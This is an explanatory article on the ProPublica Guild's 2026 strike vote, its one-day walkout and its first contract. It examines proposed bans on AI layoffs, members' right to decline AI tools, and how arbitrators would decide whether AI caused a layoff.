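# The ProPublica Guild's 2026 strike vote over AI job protections

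## Who is in the ProPublica Guild, and how does a union win a first contract?

The ProPublica Guild is the union of about 150 employees at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom based in New York. In March 2026, after more than two years of talks over a first contract, its members voted by 92% to authorize a strike. They walked out for 24 hours on April 8, and on July 31 they ratified a four-year agreement. Their demands included a ban on layoffs caused by artificial intelligence (AI), though ProPublica had never had layoffs.

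### The newsroom and the unit

ProPublica published its first investigation in 2008 and depends on donors. When its staff announced their union in June 2023, Sommer and Gurley, in *ProPublica, lauded journalism nonprofit, is latest newsroom to unionize*, counted more than $57 million in assets on its latest tax forms. They described it as comparatively insulated from the economic troubles that were costing jobs at commercial news companies. It was in fact growing. In The NewsGuild's *ProPublica workers form a union and join the Guild*, the reporter Paul Kiel recalled a staff of a few dozen in a single newsroom; by 2023 there were more than 180 people around the country. (The NewsGuild is the largest US union of journalists and part of the Communications Workers of America, or CWA. ProPublica's staff belong to its New York local, The NewsGuild of New York.)

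Both sides agree that ProPublica has never had layoffs. A company spokesperson said so on the day of the strike, in TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on the union's bargaining committee, acknowledged it in an interview with Poynter (2026), a journalism institute that covers the news business. But he said the union wanted rules in place before anyone needed them: "I'm not naive enough to believe that layoffs won't happen." The two sides therefore spent much of their time arguing over layoff terms, with no earlier layoffs at the company to use as a precedent.

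A bargaining unit is the set of jobs that one union contract covers. ProPublica's is "wall-to-wall", meaning it covers the business and operations departments as well as the newsroom. According to *ON STRIKE*, The NewsGuild's release for the April walkout, the unit includes reporters, copy editors, communications staff, software developers, reporting fellows and "development professionals", the nonprofit term for fundraisers. The unit had more than 130 members in August 2023, when ProPublica employed more than 180 people, and had grown to about 150 by the strike vote.

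The mix of jobs in the unit affects what the union bargains for. Poynter reported that business staff, whom the company often requires to live in New York City, tend to earn less than the journalists, and that local reporters tend to earn less than national ones. A ban on AI layoffs across the whole unit would have protected a fundraiser or a programmer on the same terms as an investigative reporter.

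Few of the founding members described themselves as aggrieved. "I am a very happy ProPublica employee," the Midwest reporter Jessica Lussenhop said in the launch announcement. They mostly wanted to keep a good workplace as it was while the company expanded, along with some limits on workload. Kiel told Sommer and Gurley that staff worked "insane hours October through December", when big projects come due. AI was not one of their main concerns. The Objective's *Workers at nation’s largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* traces its rise as a bargaining issue to the years after the launch, when newsrooms, including ProPublica, started their own AI projects.

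### From recognition to ratification

A union can gain the right to bargain in two ways under US law. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, describes both in *Your Right to Form a Union*. If at least 30% of workers sign cards or a petition, the agency holds an election, and the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Alternatively, the employer can voluntarily recognize the union without an election, based on evidence (usually signed cards) that most employees want it.

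ProPublica recognized the union voluntarily. The union went public on June 21, 2023, with the support of about 90% of staff. That same morning, ProPublica's president, Robin Sparkman, and editor in chief, Stephen Engelberg, told employees they planned to recognize it once they had settled the details. They did so about six weeks later, by which time support had reached 97% of eligible staff.

The union's own releases give two dates for recognition. *ON STRIKE* puts it in August 2023, as does *Ready to Strike* from NYC CLC, the city's federation of unions. But The NewsGuild's ratification announcement, *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*, says members approved the contract "three years to the day" after recognition, which would mean July 31, 2023. August is almost certainly right. The NewsGuild's announcement at the time, *ProPublica Guild wins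 voluntary recognition*, says the company recognized the union on Thursday, and July 31, 2023 was a Monday. CWA's *Bargaining Update* newsletter of August 10, 2023 says "Last Thursday", which was August 3. Members therefore approved the contract three days before the anniversary.

Once an employer recognizes a union, the two must meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and other "mandatory subjects", which are matters an employer may not change without first bargaining. The agency's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* states that the law does not compel them to reach agreement or make concessions. An employer may bargain stubbornly if it is honestly looking for a deal. It may not merely pretend to negotiate, withhold relevant information that the union asks for, or bypass the union to negotiate with employees directly.

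While talks go on, the employer also generally cannot change pay, hours or working conditions on its own, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. This restriction ends when the two sides reach agreement or "impasse", a real deadlock after sufficient good-faith effort. At impasse the employer may put its last offer into effect, though the union can argue to the NLRB that the deadlock wasn't genuine.

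In bargaining, the two sides trade proposals and counterproposals on one subject after another. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises employers, lists wages, benefits, vacations, overtime, job bidding and work rules as subjects, and notes that parties to a first contract have no foundation to work from. They have to draft every clause, whereas in a renewal most of the old text carries over and the two sides argue about changes.

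Once the negotiators have settled every term, they have a tentative agreement. It takes effect only if the union's members vote to approve it, a step called ratification, according to Museums Moving Forward's guide to union campaigns at art museums. Contracts usually last one to five years, according to the same guide, so ProPublica's four-year term is toward the long end. Once a deal is complete, federal law prohibits the employer from refusing to sign it.

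### How long a first contract takes

ProPublica's first contract took 1,093 days from recognition. The mean for US first contracts is 463 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026), so ProPublica's took well over twice as long as usual. Even without the four months between recognition and the start of bargaining in December 2023, it took roughly 950 days.

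The comparison is rough. For an earlier edition of the figure, Bloomberg Law's analyst matched contracts to NLRB records of certification elections, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, and ProPublica never had an election. A larger problem is that an average of completed contracts (553 between 2005 and 2025, in a version that Barnes & Thornburg quotes) leaves out every union that is still waiting or has given up, so the true typical wait must be longer. The Economic Policy Institute also cites a study in which 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years, so although ProPublica was slow, many other workplaces were too.

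The time it takes to win a first contract varies between newsrooms. Forbes staff ratified theirs on September 1, 2026, four years after unionizing, according to The NewsGuild's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026). Staff at the Centre Daily Times, a McClatchy newspaper in Pennsylvania, won theirs in less than four months. Josh Moyer, one of the organizers there, credited earlier unions that had fought for the same things, in Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* (2026). The unit's two priorities were pay and AI protections, so bargaining over AI does not by itself make a negotiation long.

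Barnes & Thornburg attributes the delays to how much the parties have to negotiate. The Economic Policy Institute blames employers, citing a study that found illegal employer conduct was associated with significantly later contracts. Delay can also weaken a union. An employer that has voluntarily recognized a union cannot withdraw recognition during a protected period, which ends no later than a year after the first bargaining session, according to the NLRB. For ProPublica, that period had ended by December 2024. From then on, the Guild's standing depended on keeping majority support, and units that see no results sometimes vote their union out. The Guild was in no such danger, because about nine in ten members were still willing to back a strike in the third year of talks (92% voted yes on 99% turnout).

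The Faster Labor Contracts Act would set a timetable for first-contract negotiations, moving from bargaining to mediation and, if mediation fails, to a binding decision by an arbitrator, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. House could soon pass legislation making it easier for workers*. By mid-June 2026, the House had passed the bill and the Senate was considering it.

### What a strike authorization vote does

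A strike authorization vote lets the union's bargaining committee call a strike, but it does not set a date or require the committee to call one. Headlines blur this distinction, including the union's own. The NewsGuild titled its March release *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026), but the text describes authorizing a strike and what will happen "if" the Guild calls one.

Many strike authorization votes never lead to a strike. Journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorized one in November 2026 after a year of negotiations, and by December 7 they had a tentative contract without having walked out (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). The vote works as a threat, and a lopsided result on high turnout makes the threat more believable because management can see how many people would probably stay off the job.

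How well the law protects workers who walk out depends on why they strike, not on the ballot. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* distinguishes "economic strikers", who want better pay or conditions, from workers protesting an illegal act by their employer. An employer cannot fire either group for striking. In some circumstances it can hire replacements for economic strikers, but it can never permanently replace workers protesting an illegal act. Unions therefore have good reason to describe a strike as a protest against an illegal act, and CWA later called the ProPublica walkout a "one-day unfair labor practice strike". If that description were contested, the NLRB would decide whether it was correct.

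### Job protections and how unions enforce them

Most private-sector employees in the US work "at will," meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A just cause clause allows the employer to discipline or dismiss employees only for a sufficient reason that it can prove. For instance, an editor who wanted to fire a reporter over a mistake in a story would have to show that the mistake was serious enough to justify dismissal.

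Just cause concerns individual conduct, so unions usually ask for separate seniority protection in layoffs, which bases the order of job cuts wholly or partly on length of service. MediaPost's *Newsroom Staff At 'Austin American-Statesman' Wins Tentative Contract* reports that the American-Statesman's tentative contract called for laying off the newest hires first, with some exceptions. Before its employees had a union, the Texas Tribune, a nonprofit that works with ProPublica, cut 10% of its staff in 2023, including some of its longest-serving employees, according to The NewsGuild.

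A recall list gives laid-off employees priority for new openings for a set period. ProPublica's contract sets that period at 14 months, so a copy editor laid off in January 2027 would have priority until March 2028.

A union that thinks an employer has violated federal labor law can file an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB. A charge is an allegation and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. The NewsGuild of New York filed one against ProPublica on December 19, 2023, the month bargaining began, alleging that the company had coercive workplace rules. The case stayed open for more than two and a half years. The docket, NLRB's *ProPublica, Inc* (2023), shows no ruling, only a letter of August 11, 2026 approving the charge's withdrawal, eleven days after the members ratified their contract.

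When a contract dispute goes to arbitration, an outside arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding decision on whether the contract was broken. (Under the Faster Labor Contracts Act, an arbitrator would instead write the terms of a contract.) Politico's journalists won such a case in December 2025, when an arbitrator found that the company had violated their contract by launching two AI products without notifying and consulting the union. The ProPublica Guild could not have brought a similar case during its dispute because it had no contract to enforce. When it objected to ProPublica's new AI policy in April 2026, it went to the NLRB.

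## How did the dispute lead to the 92% vote and the April strike?

During the first two years of bargaining, the ProPublica Guild kept the dispute mostly out of public view. *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages* (Sato, 2026) quoted Guild member Katie Campbell as saying that staff had been trying "to resolve this quietly for over two years". The public campaign was shorter, running from a strike pledge in the winter of 2025–26 to the walkout on April 8, and members committed to a little more at each step.

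### From a pledge to practice pickets

In 2025, the Guild joined 16 other unions at nonprofit newsrooms in a campaign for "news not slop" ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output). According to The Objective, the unions wanted contracts to limit generative AI, including through a ban on layoffs. They drew on language from unionized nonprofits such as the climate magazine Grist and the California news site CalMatters. So the Guild and other unions were already seeking a layoff ban, the clause that attracted most of the attention in 2026, before the strike vote.

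NYC CLC then announced that more than 80% of the unit's roughly 150 members, or more than 120 people, had signed a pledge saying they were prepared to strike unless ProPublica agreed to a fair contract. Bargaining had by then gone on for over two years, so the announcement came in December 2025 at the earliest.

The pledge had no formal force, so the bargaining committee could not have called a strike based on it, but it let organizers count their supporters before risking a vote. Members who signed also accepted that they would probably lose pay, and the Guild set up a strike fund for those who could not afford to miss a day's wages.

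In February 2026, members held practice pickets in New York, Washington, Chicago and Austin. They marched outside the office with signs but did not stop work. The NewsGuild dated its photograph of the Washington picket February 11, about five weeks before the strike ballot closed.

### The vote

Voting ended on the evening of Thursday, March 19. The NewsGuild reported that 99% of the unit took part and that 92% voted yes, but it did not give the number of ballots. If the unit had exactly 150 members, about 149 voted, and 92% of those, or about 137, voted yes. Roughly a dozen people voted without voting yes, and one or two did not vote. The union gives the unit's size only as "about 150", so the estimates of total votes and yes votes could each be off by several.

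The ballot showed somewhat more support than the pledge had. If the pledge total was still close to 80% by then, at least a dozen people who had not promised to strike voted to authorize one. Authorizing a strike is a different commitment from promising to join one, since many members who voted yes may have expected the threat to be enough.

Several accounts of the vote contain errors. CWA's *Support ProPublica Journalists’ Fight for Justice* reported that 99% of voting members authorized the strike, but 99% was the turnout, and 92% of those who voted authorized it. Muldowney (2026), in *The Journalists Striking Over AI*, applied the 92% to all 150 workers instead of only those who voted. Because turnout was so high, this error adds just one vote. thehuman2ai's *ProPublica newsroom strike over AI* (2026), a summary of an article in the trade publication Nieman Lab, dated the vote to March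 20, the day after it closed.

The authorization also had a limit that most coverage left out. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reported that the vote authorized five strike days, four of which remained at the end of April. The cap protects members from an open-ended loss of income, but it also lets management work out the most it could lose under the current vote. Reuters journalists took a greater risk in November 2026 by authorizing an open-ended strike. It would have been their first since 1980 if their committee had called it, according to Culpepper (2026), in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*.

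### What members were asking for

AI was one of four main subjects in dispute. The Guild also wanted just cause, seniority protection, and raises that kept up with the cost of living. Its wage demand included closing gaps between groups of staff, such as local and national reporters. Jeremy Kohler, a reporter based in St. Louis, told The Objective that he had traveled to Chicago to picket because "we're doing some really powerful journalism, and we want to be paid fairly."

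No one appears to have polled members on how they ranked these demands, and the strike vote does not show which demands led members to vote yes. The union's lists of demands give some indication, though their order changed during the dispute. When NYC CLC publicized the pledge, AI came last, after job security, discipline and wages. In the March announcement of the vote, The NewsGuild put job security and seniority first and AI second. On the day of the strike, AI was listed first.

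This may reflect publicity as much as members' priorities, because by April reporters were treating the dispute as a story about AI. But Sato, who spoke to members on the day of the walkout, also concluded that they wanted protection from AI layoffs "above all", along with a say in how ProPublica used the tools.

The two sides seem to have disagreed less over pay than over job security. Mark Olalde, the bargaining committee member, had helped unionize a newspaper owned by Gannett, the chain now called USA Today Co. He told Poynter that ProPublica's managers were not resisting the union "the same way on wages" or benefits as Gannett had. But he thought their positions on AI and job protections closely resembled Gannett's, which surprised him in a nonprofit. A ProPublica spokesperson said its salaries and benefits already exceeded those at many other news organizations.

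The union said management had "refused to agree" to "industry-standard" just cause protections. The company's spokesperson replied that its proposals on just cause and other issues mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker. If that is right, management had offered some form of just cause by April, and the two sides were still arguing over how strong it would be. The union's statement is compatible with this, though a casual reader would take it to mean that management had rejected just cause outright.

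The AI demands are hard to separate completely from the others. Seniority protection long predates generative AI, but the union told Poynter it needed the rule partly because an industry adopting AI was more likely to cut jobs. So a member who cared mainly about seniority could also have been worried about AI.

Campbell told Sato that staff held varying opinions about AI, and that some saw it as a way to automate tedious tasks and free up time for larger ones. ProPublica reporters had used AI tools in an investigation of nonprofits that were dropping diversity programs. Agnel Philip, the data reporter who chaired the unit, told CJR that ProPublica had so far been conservative with AI. He wanted "a seat at that table" while newsrooms were still working out how to use it.

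### The 24-hour strike

Nearly three weeks passed between the vote and the walkout. On Monday, April 6, the union filed an unfair labor practice charge over the AI policy that ProPublica had introduced in March. The next day Jon Schleuss, national president of The NewsGuild, wrote to the company urging it to accept fair contract language on AI. The Guild warned in its own statement the same day that management was putting itself "on the wrong side of history". The strike began on Wednesday.

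Members picketed outside ProPublica's offices in New York, Chicago and Washington. The New York picket ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with a 12:30 p.m. rally where Guild members, national union officials and city labor leaders were due to speak. Strikers marched around Scabby the Rat, a giant inflatable rat that US unions bring to labor disputes. Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI* quoted one chant, "Because you can't replace us with AI!" Some strikers carried signs reading "On ULP Strike"; ULP stands for unfair labor practice.

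About two dozen people picketed in New York, according to Nieman Lab's report, which Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists* quoted at length. About 150 were on strike, but the unit is scattered around the country, and members could strike without picketing.

For the same reason, the union also called for a 24-hour "digital picket line", asking the public not to visit ProPublica's website, follow its social media or read its stories on other platforms. The Stand's *WA unions* (2026), a daily roundup from a labor news site in Washington State, left out all ProPublica articles that day. Guild members withdrew from a ProPublica online panel on how to use its database of political appointees' financial disclosures. A petition for the union's supporters went up the same day and had about 4,200 signatures by Thursday morning.

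These tactics probably cost ProPublica little money. It depends on donors, so losing readers for a day does not reduce its income as it would for a site that sells advertising, and long investigations can usually wait a day. The tactics posed a greater risk to its reputation. Many donors presumably give because they admire its reporting on powerful institutions, and a picket line outside the office could make them wonder how it treats its own staff. Susan DeCarava, president of The NewsGuild of New York, appealed to a similar concern when she called the members "key to the company's reputation for excellence".

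Olalde said the unit had not "rushed into" the decision, which he blamed on the length of the negotiations and what he saw as management's refusal to compromise. ProPublica answered that it was committed to a fair first contract and that it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work. By the end of April, the strike had not led to a settlement, and the Guild had not ruled out using its other four days.

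### Was it the first US newsroom strike over AI?

Much of the coverage called the ProPublica action a first, but sources differed on what kind of first it was. Nieman Lab's newsletter *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) headlined the March vote "ProPublica's union authorizes the first U.S. newsroom strike over AI protections". Muldowney called the strikers the first journalists to take strike action over AI. The Objective made the broader claim that the walkout was the first US work stoppage called partly over generative AI. That is wrong because Hollywood's screenwriters struck for months in 2023 with limits on AI among their main demands.

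Nieman Lab's April article made a narrower claim, that this was the first time a "major" US newsroom had gone on strike "partly" to demand protection from AI-related layoffs. CJR likewise wrote that the strike addressed AI "among other concerns". The New York Times headline was "ProPublica Journalists Strike for a Day, Partly Over A.I." The passage of the Times article that The Stand reproduced called the strike the first major labor action at ProPublica and made no claim about the industry.

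The strike was partly about AI. Just cause, seniority and wages were also unsettled on April 8, and the union named all three as reasons for the walkout. A newsroom strike over AI alone would be hard to find, because unions bargain over a whole contract at once and strike when the overall offer falls short.

However, ProPublica's staff were not the first journalists to strike partly over AI. Journalists at the Democrat and Chronicle, a Gannett newspaper in Rochester, New York, went on strike on April 6, 2024, almost exactly two years earlier. Their demands included a living wage and protection from the misuse of AI in news coverage, according to Rochester Business Journal's *Striking Rochester D&C journalists demand ‘living wage’ from Gannett* (2024). Justin Murphy, the local union's vice-chair, said in MediaPost's *Workers At Rochester Paper Go On Strike* that the company had not gone far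 enough on AI protections, among other points. WXXI News (2024), the city's public broadcaster, listed the use of AI under job security, which was also a concern for ProPublica's staff.

Murphy told Digiday, in *Gannett’s new contract language around AI unsettles local union*, that the union wanted Gannett to acknowledge in writing that it would not use AI to replace journalists or their work. The Rochester strike also lasted 19 days, much longer than ProPublica's. Staff later won a contract, as NewsGuild's *Rochester Democrat & Chronicle and Canandaigua Daily Messenger Journalists Win New Contract* announced.

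A 2023 walkout may also be a precedent, though the evidence is thin. On June 5 of that year, hundreds of journalists at two dozen Gannett papers walked out, mainly to protest cost-cutting and demand new leadership (Fortune, 2023). The Rochester paper took part, and *Journalists On Strike in This New York City*, a short item from the Buffalo radio station WBUF, included protection from the misuse of AI among the Rochester staff's demands. AI was at most a local issue in that much larger protest, whereas the 2024 strike is the clear counterexample.

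Nieman Lab's version is accurate only because it includes the word "major". The Rochester union had 25 members in 2024, and the newsroom had shrunk from 86 employees in 2011 to 21. ProPublica's unit was six times as large as the Rochester union, and its journalism has a national audience. It is reasonable to call only ProPublica's strike major, but a reader who sees just "first newsroom strike over AI" would miss that distinction.

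ProPublica's strike vote was not the first at a major newsroom to involve AI protections, so the claim about the vote is weaker than the claim about the walkout. In June 2025, members at Vox Media, which owns Vox.com, The Verge and other sites, authorized a strike with 90% of a 250-member unit in favor, according to Writers Guild of America East's *Vox Media Union Authorize Strike* (2025). That is about 225 people, more than ProPublica's entire unit. They were seeking AI protections among other terms, and TheWrap's *Vox Media Union Pledges to Strike Without New Deal Addressing AI* described the demand as protection against AI taking their jobs.

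Smaller units had voted even earlier. In January 2024, staff at Onion, Inc., whose titles included the satirical site The Onion and the sports site Deadspin, pledged to strike over several issues. One of them emphasized "the need for fair pay and AI protections" in Writers Guild of America East's *The Onion’s Staff is Ready to Strike* (2024). Later that month, 97% of voters approved a strike, according to the union's *WGA East Authorizes ULP Strike at Onion Inc* (2024).

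The closest parallel to ProPublica is the Ziff Davis Creators Guild, another unit of The NewsGuild of New York, which represents staff at Mashable, PCMag and Lifehacker. In July 2024 it threatened to walk out during Prime Day, Amazon's two-day sale. Nieman Lab (2024) wrote that the union had voted to authorize the walkout, but the NewsGuild of New York's announcement, *NYGUILD TO ZIFF DAVIS* (2024), described a "strike authorization pledge" signed by 92% of the unit's 62 members, or about 57 people. ProPublica's figure was also 92%, but it is the share of yes votes among ballots cast rather than a share of the whole membership.

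The announcement mentioned only a fair contract, not AI. But the deal that the two sides announced on July 15, the day before the sale, included AI protections, among them a ban on AI layoffs. The Ziff Davis union thus won, without striking, the clause that ProPublica's staff later struck for. The sites were due to publish about 100 Prime Day articles, most with links that earn the company a commission, and a walkout would have stopped that work on two of the busiest days of the year. An investigative nonprofit has no comparable deadline, which may help explain why the ProPublica Guild had to go further to apply pressure.

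ProPublica's strike was arguably the first at a large national newsroom in which a ban on AI layoffs was a leading demand. DeCarava expected more conflicts of this kind, and another came within seven weeks. On May 26, journalists at four McClatchy newspapers in Washington State and one in Idaho struck for a day over pay, limits on AI and pressure to produce clickbait, as West (2026) reported in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*. The union there had already made progress on AI, but wage talks had been deadlocked for months. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at The Tacoma News Tribune, connected the two issues. She said managers were telling the union they could not afford to pay more, "then turning around and spending money on AI."

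## What would a ban on AI layoffs have done, and what else did the union ask for?

The ProPublica Guild's best-known AI demand was a ban on AI layoffs, but Mark Olalde of its bargaining committee told Sato that the union wanted a whole "AI article", meaning a section of the contract devoted to AI. The article would have made some of ProPublica's existing practices binding and given staff new rights, including a say over new tools and a limited right to refuse them.

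### What the Guild proposed

Neither side appears to have published the text of the proposed layoff ban, and accounts of it differ. According to Slashdot's extracts from Nieman Lab's report, the union asked for language to prohibit layoffs "resulting from AI adoption". Scott's *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* describes a commitment not to replace jobs with AI. Jon Schleuss of The NewsGuild went further in a letter to management, calling for language "prohibiting any potential for artificial intelligence to replace journalists and other workers", as quoted in People's World's *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*.

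A ban on layoffs protects people who already have jobs, while a ban on replacing jobs would also stop the company from using software to do a departed copy editor's work. Nieman Lab's version is the narrowest and reads most like contract language, so it is probably the closest to what the Guild proposed.

The union also offered to bargain over AI issues as they arose during the contract. Management ruled that out, according to remarks by Olalde that Muldowney relayed. Most contract terms stay fixed until the contract expires, but the union's proposal would have left AI open to negotiation.

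In 2025, ProPublica joined a fellowship program run by the Lenfest Institute to explore an AI system that would help its engagement team sort and route tips from the public, The Objective reported. Under the Guild's proposal, talks about such a project might have covered who would check the system's mistakes and what would happen to the staff who had been sorting tips by hand. A duty to bargain is weaker than the veto that staff at EdSource, a California education site, were asking for in April 2026. They wanted generative AI tools to need the union's approval as well as management's, according to CJR.

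The union also wanted individual members to have the right to decline AI tools. Olalde told Poynter that they should be able to refuse a tool without punishment if they believed "in good faith" that it would put errors into their work, slow them down or break the company's own ethical guidelines. Because good faith depends on whether a belief is honest, the clause would have protected a reporter who refused to let a chatbot summarize court records for fear that it would invent a ruling, even if the summaries later turned out to be accurate.

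Just cause alone would have protected that reporter less. Arbitrators generally expect employees to follow an order first and file a complaint afterward, unless the order is dangerous or illegal. A reporter who refused could lose, even with a good argument about accuracy. The Guild's version was still narrower than the protection at Inside Higher Ed, where the company cannot require journalists to use AI in their work, according to NewsGuild (2025).

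Bauder (2026), in *More complex by the day*, reported that the Guild also wanted commitments on disclosure and on the role of humans whenever the newsroom used AI. ProPublica's policy already called for journalists to review AI-assisted work and tell readers about it. Olalde told Scott that the union agreed with those principles but wanted them in the contract. Management can rewrite a policy on its own, but it needs the union's agreement to change the contract, and the union can take violations of the contract to arbitration.

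Clauses like these are hard to draft. Alex Mahadevan, who studies AI and journalism at Poynter, told Bauder that newsrooms use AI at so many stages that disclosing every use would sometimes do readers a disservice. He thought rules requiring human involvement were fair but open to interpretation. For instance, if a chatbot answers readers' questions on a news site, it isn't obvious that any human has edited the answers.

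Olalde told Poynter that the union had made "concession after concession" on AI by April, though he did not list them. Its earlier proposals were presumably broader.

### The "news not slop" guardrails

Much of this came from the Guild's 2025 campaign with 16 other nonprofit newsroom unions. The Objective lists the five guardrails they sought:

- the right to keep bargaining over generative AI as newsrooms adopt it;
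- no layoffs because of it;
- a commitment not to monitor how staff use AI tools;
- a policy on editorial integrity and disclosure;
- union consent and compensation before a publisher licenses its work to train generative AI.

The guardrail on monitoring supports the right to decline, which would do little for journalists who were penalized for declining. Workplace AI tools often record who used them, how often and for what. A manager could use those records to mark down people who rarely use the tools, or to work out which tasks no longer need a person. Journalists at the Idaho Statesman, a McClatchy paper, had a related worry. Bryan Clark, an officer of their union, told CJR that reporters who kept their bylines off AI-generated stories feared falling behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track.

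A US employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write on the job, so it can license its archive to an AI company without asking or paying them. By April 2025, OpenAI had content-sharing deals with more than 20 publishers, covering 160 outlets, according to The Objective. The nonprofit unions wanted a share of the proceeds and the power to block such deals. That went further than the New York Times union's proposal, which Nieman Lab described as a share of the licensing revenue.

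The Guild cited the guardrails as a set just before its strike, but its negotiators seem to have said little in public about monitoring or licensing. On a related issue, Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that the company had assured the union it would not use AI to create digital replicas of employees' work.

The NewsGuild launched a national campaign using the slogan on December 1, 2025. NewsGuild's *STANDING UP TO PROTECT JOURNALISM FROM AI SLOP* (2025) announced a week of social media posts, a petition for readers and an online town hall, on behalf of 27,000 members across North America. The launch coincided with news of the Politico arbitration ruling, which gave the union a recent example of an arbitrator enforcing an AI clause.

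### How a union enforces a layoff ban

Under a ban, ProPublica could still have called layoffs a budget cut. The union would then have had to challenge them by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the company had broken the contract. Union and company representatives meet to try to settle a grievance, and if they fail, the union can usually take it to arbitration.

The outcome of the hearing depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Under just cause, the employer has to prove its case. In most other contract disputes, including those over layoffs, the union brings the claim and has to prove it. The Guild would therefore have had to show that AI caused the job losses. A contract can instead require the company to prove that AI was not the cause, but nobody has described the Guild's proposal as including such a requirement.

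The company would hold most of the evidence. An arbitrator would want to see its budgets, records of when it bought the tool and planned the cuts, and any memo that justified the purchase by promising savings on staff. Testimony about who does the work now would matter too. If the company withheld records that the union was entitled to see, the arbitrator might assume they would hurt the company's case.

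If the clause is ambiguous, arbitrators often look at how the two sides negotiated it. A union that first proposed broad wording and then accepted something narrower can expect the employer to bring up the change at the hearing. Concessions made to get a contract signed can weaken the union's case years later.

The Politico case gives only partial guidance on how such a hearing would go. The contract there required 60 days' notice of new AI uses, followed by bargaining, according to People's World's *Guild launches ‘News, Not Slop’ drive*. The arbitrator could compare those requirements with what Politico had done, and also considered the errors in the AI-generated copy and the lack of human review. It is fairly simple to decide whether a company gave notice, but harder to decide why it eliminated a job, because that means working out what its managers would have done without the software.

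If the union won, an arbitrator would usually order the company to give the employees their jobs back, with lost pay minus whatever they had earned elsewhere. The arbitrator probably would not order the company to stop using the tool, since a layoff ban doesn't prohibit that. A win would also take time. One of the disputed Politico products covered the Democratic convention of August 2024, and Politico's union announced its victory about 15 months later.

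### An invented example: a desk of six

An imaginary newsroom has revenue of $10 million a year. Six people on its audience desk write newsletters, headlines and social media posts. In January the company gives them an AI tool that drafts all three. By June revenue has fallen by 8%, or $800,000. In July the company lays off two of the six, saving $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, and makes up the rest by cutting travel and events. It tells staff that the fall in revenue caused the layoffs.

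The company can reasonably argue that it needed to save money and would have laid off nobody without the shortfall. But the union can point out that an 8% cut to a desk of six comes to about half a job, and the company cut two. If the tool saves each person 12 hours a week, it saves the desk 72 hours, or 1.8 full-time jobs, which is close to the two that were cut.

Both sides could be right if the company had to cut something because revenue fell and chose this desk because of the tool. The outcome would then depend on how the clause describes the link between AI and a layoff.

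| Wording of the ban | What the arbitrator would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs "solely because of" AI | Was AI the only cause? | The company wins, because revenue was also a cause |
| No layoffs "due to" or "as a result of" AI | Would the layoffs have happened without the tool? | Either side could win |
| No layoffs caused "in whole or in part" by AI | Did the tool contribute to the decision? | The union probably wins |

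"Due to" and "as a result of" mean much the same thing. US courts usually read such phrases to require but-for causation, meaning that the event would not have happened without the cause. Arbitrators do not have to follow the courts, but many would probably start with the same test.

Even then, the rest of the wording affects whether the clause protects the number of jobs or the people in them. Under the Ziff Davis contract, AI "shall not result in layoffs", according to MediaPost. The imaginary company could argue that it would have laid off two people somewhere anyway, so the tool did not add to the total. ABC News agreed not to lay off current employees "due to" generative AI, according to CJR's summary. That wording raises the question of whether the two people laid off would have kept their jobs if the company had never bought the tool, and they might well have. An arbitrator could decide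 that the distinction is too fine, but a lawyer for either side would certainly raise it.

The Ziff Davis contract uses the phrase "in whole or in part" in its rule on disclosing AI content to readers. An employer could argue that the negotiators knew the broader phrase and chose not to apply it to layoffs.

The ProPublica Guild's reported wording, layoffs "resulting from AI adoption", falls in the middle row of the table, where the outcome depends on the facts. It would help the union a great deal to have an email from the head of the desk saying that four people could now run it, or evidence that the remaining four were producing as much as six had. The company would have the better case if revenue had fallen by 40% instead of 8%, or if the desk's output had dropped by a third after the layoffs.

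If the union won after 15 months and both employees had earned $80,000 a year, one who found no other work would be owed $100,000, while one who spent the last 12 months in a job paying $60,000 a year would be owed $40,000. The company would also have to take both of them back. Even a weak clause can therefore make managers cautious, because they might lose and the back pay grows until the case is decided. Management's counter-offer of expanded severance for AI-related layoffs would have led to the same dispute over whether AI caused a layoff, but with extra money at stake instead of a job.

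### What the ban would have missed

If two people on the imaginary desk had quit instead, the company could have left their jobs empty. The desk would be just as small and the tool would be doing just as much of the work, with no layoffs. The New Republic's contract addresses this by barring the use of AI to fill vacant positions or reduce pay, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, and the Ziff Davis contract has similar terms.

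Buyouts are another way around a ban, since an employee who accepts money to leave does so voluntarily. The Associated Press offered them to more than 120 staff in April 2026, according to their union, whose contract already had language against using AI to displace staff. ProPublica's unit includes reporting fellows. If their appointments run for a fixed term, ProPublica could appoint fewer next time without laying anyone off. Freelancers are normally outside a bargaining unit, so the union would have no grievance to file if a newsroom replaced a freelance translator with software.

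A ban also doesn't affect how the job changes for those who stay. The four people left on the desk might spend their days correcting machine drafts. Tony Winton is chief administrative officer of the News Media Guild, which represents AP staff. In Gretel Kahn's Reuters Institute article, *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, he said it was harder to settle what a newsroom may do with AI when the number of staff stays the same. Kahn also asked whether using AI would be optional and whether everyone would get training.

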